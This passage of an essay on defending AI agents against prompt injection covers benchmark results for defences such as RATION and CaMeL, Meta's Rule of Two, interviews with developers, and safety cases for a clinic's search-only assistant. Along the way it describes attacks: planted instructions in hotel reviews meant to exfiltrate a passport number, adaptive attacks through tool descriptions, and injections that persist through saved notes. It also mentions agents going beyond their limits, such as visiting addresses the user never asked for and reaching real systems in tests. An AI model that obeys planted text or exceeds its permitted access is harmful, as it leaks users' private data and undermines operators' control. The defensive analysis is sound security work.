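| Twin Agent | 20.5% | 54.9% | 0.3% | 4.1% |
| RATION | 16.5% | 69.1% | 1.4% | 57.3% |

On the other two sets, RATION reduced the share of successful attacks from 62.5% to 0.0% (AgentDojo) and from 46.8% to 0.0% (ASB). Tool Filter, which restricts the tools available to the agent, blocked every attack on AgentDyn but also prevented the agent from completing any task. That is a serious drawback for an agent that needs those tools. A search-only assistant loses much less because its users expect it only to answer questions.

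Du and colleagues also added the controls one at a time. On AgentDyn, limits on the values in individual calls reduced the attack success rate from 53.7% to 22.4%. Adding the user's stated totals lowered it to 9.1%, then the list of permitted tools lowered it to 5.9%, and the limits on usual activity lowered it to 1.4%. The order probably affects how much each control seems to contribute, since the later ones had fewer attacks left to stop. Still, the result supports checking what goes into a call as well as which tool the model uses.

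On DTap's telecom tasks, fixed attacks against RATION succeeded 6.4% of the time, while two automated methods that revised their attacks using knowledge of the defence reached 12.0% and 15.7%. The successful adaptive attacks mostly exploited the written descriptions of what each tool does. When the researchers restored trusted descriptions before each run, both adaptive rates fell to 1.2%. An operator whose model has only two tools can write both descriptions into the program instead of loading them from outside.

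In another test, with no attacker, the agent requested a page and received an ordinary "not found" error. It responded unsafely in 83.3% of runs without a defence, for example by trying addresses the user had not requested, and in none with RATION. These percentages are rough because they could come from as few as 12 runs. Missing pages are common on the web, so a search assistant that opens live pages could run into the same problem in ordinary use.

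RATION would need some changes to contain a misbehaving model. It treats the user's request as trustworthy, so it isn't designed to stop a malicious user and could miss instructions hidden in text the user pastes. If a request matches no known category, RATION permits every available tool and applies the loosest activity limits so that unusual tasks remain possible. A cautious operator would instead give unfamiliar requests the fewest tools.

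### Separating untrusted text from the power to act

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes keeping untrusted text, such as a hostile page, away from the part of the system that chooses actions. RATION instead lets the agent read the page and then checks the agent's actions.

One way to do this is to use two models. In the Lisbon example, the first model has the booking tool but never reads a review. The second reads reviews but has no tools, and can reply only by filling in a form. For each hotel, the form asks whether the entrance is step-free and accepts "yes", "no" or "unknown". Software checks the form and passes it to the first model. If a review contains a planted instruction to send the passport number somewhere, the second model can't pass it on, because the form accepts only those three answers.

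With ten hotels and three possible answers for each, the form can still carry at most 10 × log₂ 3, or about 16 bits, of information. That is too little for a passport number or a persuasive paragraph but, as with the yes-or-no oracle, enough for a false "yes" about the steps.

Software can also enforce limits by fixing the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. It records which tools the user's request calls for and in what order. A page the agent reads later can influence the wording of a summary but cannot add a step. But in many tasks, the right steps depend on what the agent finds. For example, if the first hotel is full, a fixed plan may leave the user without a room.

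CaMeL and Twin Agent both separate untrusted content from the part of the system that can act. On AgentDyn, they stopped almost every attack but completed only 1.1% and 4.1% of the tasks while under attack. CaMeL completed none even when there was no attack. These figures come from the developers of a competing system, who sometimes had to rebuild rival defences themselves. It is still plausible that separation reduces task completion, because AgentDyn tests replanning, which separation makes difficult.

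In a search-only assistant, the model that reads the pages usually also writes the answer, but the operator can still separate reading from searching. The software could have one model write the search query from the user's messages alone, and give the resulting pages to another model with no search tool. Instructions planted in a page then cannot make the assistant put the passport number in its next query. However, the assistant can no longer follow up on something it has just read, and the query-writing model might still leak the number on its own, since the number is in the user's messages.

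### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) starts with a hypothetical Email-Bot that reads new messages, looks through the rest of the inbox, and sends replies. A stranger could email the bot instructions to find a private message and forward it. The attack needs all three of these abilities, each of which is useful.

Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a repost of Meta's text, gives the rule. Until research provides a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

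- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

If a task requires all three, the agent should work under supervision, such as human approval, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*.

A search-only assistant can still break the rule, because a live search communicates externally even if the assistant has no tool for changing anything. The assistant in the Lisbon conversation has all three properties because it reads reviews by strangers, has the family's passport number, and sends queries to an outside company. It would have had only two if the family had not pasted the airline confirmation. Operators cannot reliably control what users paste, so they should assume that private data is present. Cached search is then the easiest way to comply.

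Meta's diagram labels any combination of two properties "Safe". That is reasonable for the worst effects of prompt injection, but too strong for misbehaviour in general. A model with private data and an outside connection satisfies the rule if it reads nothing untrustworthy, but it could still leak the data if its training has left it with a tendency to do so. A model that reads hostile pages and has private data, but no outside connection, can still give the user a false answer.

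The rule also applies within a session, so memory can undermine it. An assistant might read a hostile page on Monday and save an instruction from it as a note. On Tuesday it might handle private data with an outside connection while reading only its own notes. Each session appears to have only two properties, but the attacker's text is present in both sessions. The operator has to erase the notes or treat them as untrusted.

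### What developers do in practice

In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers, each from a different product team, who build agents for users. Each developer took one risk that their team had tried to reduce and listed its causes, its consequences and the controls for each.

Eight developers described limiting an agent's tools or how it could use them, and nine described controlling which data and tools it could reach. One of them described a rule close to the Rule of Two. If a sales database held confidential data and the company had not approved Google Search to receive it, the agent would "never call those two combinations". Seven required people to confirm, approve or revise the agent's actions. Fifteen made the agent more predictable with fixed steps or answer formats, and one replaced a flexible agent with a predefined workflow.

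These counts show which controls came up in interviews about particular risks, so other teams may have used the same controls without mentioning them. All the developers worked for one company and had experience addressing such risks, so developers elsewhere may do less.

Many teams also relied on written policies in the agent's instructions, and eight developers worried that agents would violate them. One concluded that "the constraints [to the agent] are not really constraints". Seventeen worried that their controls behaved inconsistently, often because the control was itself a language model. A second model can catch some of the first model's mistakes, but it may fail on the same confusing text, unlike a program that compares a tool's name with a list.

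The developers had strong reasons to keep limits loose. Twelve described a trade-off between reducing risk and keeping the agent useful, and 22 mentioned the engineering work that controls require. One said that the more a team limits the tools, the less valuable the product becomes. Commercial pressure also widened ChatGPT's limits. A team may postpone building a limit, without ever deciding it is unnecessary, because customers are waiting for another feature.

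### Turning a limit into a claim that people can check

"The assistant can only search" is ambiguous because it could describe an instruction, a setting or a firewall. An operator who writes a safety case has to specify which. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with a claim, the evidence for it, and the reasoning that connects them. Engineers have long used safety cases in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

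*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and sorts the claims people make about AI systems into types. An "access-limited" claim might be that a system cannot connect to external databases or internet addresses. A "tool-use limited" claim might be that it can run only approved tools in an isolated environment. Both depend on controls that the operator imposes.

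Other claims depend on the model, as when an operator might claim that training makes it refuse harmful requests. The evidence for such a claim comes from testing the model's behaviour, and a new kind of prompt could overturn it. The evidence for a tool limit can also include the program's code, its permissions and the firewall settings, along with attempts to break through the limit. Lee, Zhu and colleagues count a separate filter that refuses requests as an outside control.

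Their argument for controls is useful because it accepts that the model might be dangerous. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The system could cause serious harm.
2. Its controls prevent it from using the abilities that would cause the harm.
3. Nobody will modify it in a way that removes those controls.
4. Nobody will steal the model and run it elsewhere.

A reviewer can question each step separately. For a search-only assistant, step 3 is probably the weakest because companies often add tools. Step 2 covers only harms that require an ability the controls have removed, so bad advice needs its own claim and evidence.

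The claim also has to cover every route. In one of the paper's examples, a system with no external network access cannot exfiltrate sensitive data. That holds for data the system would send directly, but not for data in a link that the user clicks. To claim that no data can leave, an operator must also control what appears on the screen.

In 2026 tests, agents reached real systems despite their developers' intended limits, in some cases because of misconfiguration. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had access to a software-package server, which a search-only assistant lacks, so it could not fail in the same way. But a search-only assistant's configuration can also differ from what its operator intended. For example, an operator may believe that search uses stored pages when a forgotten setting still permits live requests, and only a test of the deployed system would reveal the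 error.

### A search-only assistant for a clinic

Suppose a clinic wants an assistant on its website that answers questions such as whether to fast before a blood test. The numbers in this design are illustrative starting points that the clinic would adjust after watching how patients use the assistant.

The assistant has two tools. One searches the clinic's collection of pages and accepts a query of up to 200 characters. The other ends the chat and accepts no text. A small program between the model and these tools rejects any other request. The program's account can read the collection but cannot change it, and a firewall prevents the search service from opening outside connections.

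The clinic does not connect the assistant to medical records, appointments or staff email. Patients will still type their symptoms and names despite the notice on the page, so the clinic designs the system as if every chat contains private data. If the clinic rents its model from an outside company, that company receives the chats. The firewall cannot prevent this, so the clinic has to choose a company it trusts and agree with it on what it may keep.

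Staff choose the pages for the search index, and a second person approves each one. Software converts the pages to plain text and removes anything a human reader could not see. Each page has a review date, and each version of the index has a number. If a page is missing, the program does not fetch it from the web, and the assistant tells the patient it has no approved information and gives the clinic's telephone number. This will frustrate some patients, but a clinic has more reason than a travel company to give no answer rather than an unreviewed one.

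The model writes plain text and cites pages by number. The program adds each page's title, date and link, so the model cannot put a patient's details into a web address or load an image. The approved passage appears next to the answer. Patients might rarely compare the two, so for medicine doses the program could show only the passage.

The assistant has no memory between chats. The program erases each conversation from the assistant's working data when the chat closes or after 30 minutes without a message, and it never adds transcripts to the search index. Otherwise, one patient's words, including anything they pasted, could appear in another patient's answer.

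The clinic also needs a stop that doesn't depend on the model's behavior. The program allows 20 turns per chat and three searches per turn. O'Brien and colleagues list caps on a model's function calls among the restrictions developers can use. They suggest automatic triggers for failures that happen quickly and manual ones for problems the automatic ones miss. In this design, staff can switch off the whole assistant with one control, and patients then see an ordinary search page and the telephone number. This fallback makes it easier for staff to use the switch when they are unsure.

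Ending a chat needs more care at a clinic than on a travel site, so the program enforces the warning and the crisis exception that Anthropic leaves to Claude. When its classifier detects a crisis, the program also lifts the turn limit, displays emergency numbers, and offers to connect the patient to a staff member. The classifier will miss some crises, so the emergency numbers stay on screen in every chat.

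The program keeps a log that the model can't read or change. For each attempted call, the log records the time, the tool, the query, whether the program allowed the call, and the versions of the model and the index. Queries can reveal illnesses, so only a few people can read them, and the clinic deletes the query text after 30 days but keeps the counts. The program alerts staff when the model requests a tool that doesn't exist. The request does no harm, but it may be the first sign of a planted instruction or a faulty model update.

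The clinic can now write its limits as claims and try to disprove them:

| Claim | Test | Result that disproves it |
|---|---|---|
| Only search and ending the chat can run | Send the program requests for many other tools, including misspelled names | Any other tool runs |
| Search never contacts an outside site | Search for test addresses that the clinic controls, then check those sites' logs | A visit appears |
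| Nothing carries over between chats | Put a unique phrase in one chat and ask about it in another | The phrase comes back |
| The model cannot put data in a link | Make the model's output contain links and image addresses | The screen shows a working link or loads an image |
| The limits on turns and searches always apply | Replace the model with a script that keeps going | The chat continues past a limit outside a crisis |

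Most of these tests, including the last one, don't need a language model. The limits are supposed to hold whatever the model does, so a tester can replace it with a simple script that makes the worst possible requests. The script won't behave well because it detects a test, as a capable model might. It can't measure whether the assistant gives good medical information, so the clinic also needs clinicians to grade real answers.

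The clinic repeats the relevant tests whenever it changes the model, the tools, the permissions, the source of the pages or the way answers appear. It also needs its supplier to give advance notice of model updates. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out that suppliers may update models without telling the organisations that use them, which can invalidate old evidence.

Sooner or later, someone will ask for the assistant to book appointments. Before adding that tool, the clinic would do the following:

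1. *Look for an alternative.* A link to the existing booking form may give patients most of the benefit without giving the model a new action.
2. *Rewrite the claims.* "The assistant cannot change anything" becomes "the assistant can make one appointment for the patient who has logged in".
3. *Put the new limits in the program.* The patient's identity comes from the login, never from the model. The model can choose only from available times, and it cannot cancel or move an appointment.
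4. *Attack the limits with a script.* The script asks for other patients' appointments, invalid times and second bookings. If even one request succeeds, the clinic fixes the flaw and starts again.
5. *Test the model with a fake booking service.* The clinic runs 3,000 chats, some with planted instructions, and goes ahead only if none produces a wrong booking.
6. *Start small.* Staff approve each booking for the first month, and the tool switches itself off on a set date unless a named person renews it.

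The renewal date reverses the usual pressure to widen limits, because keeping the tool now requires a decision and removing it does not.

Booking would also change how the Rule of Two applies. The assistant would have private data and the power to change something, so it should not read untrustworthy text without supervision. It is reasonable to trust pages that two members of staff have approved, but not text that a patient pastes into the chat, so the program has to take the patient's identity from the login, and the patient should confirm each booking. If the clinic later wants the assistant to read outside websites too, it has to test them together with booking, even if each has passed alone.
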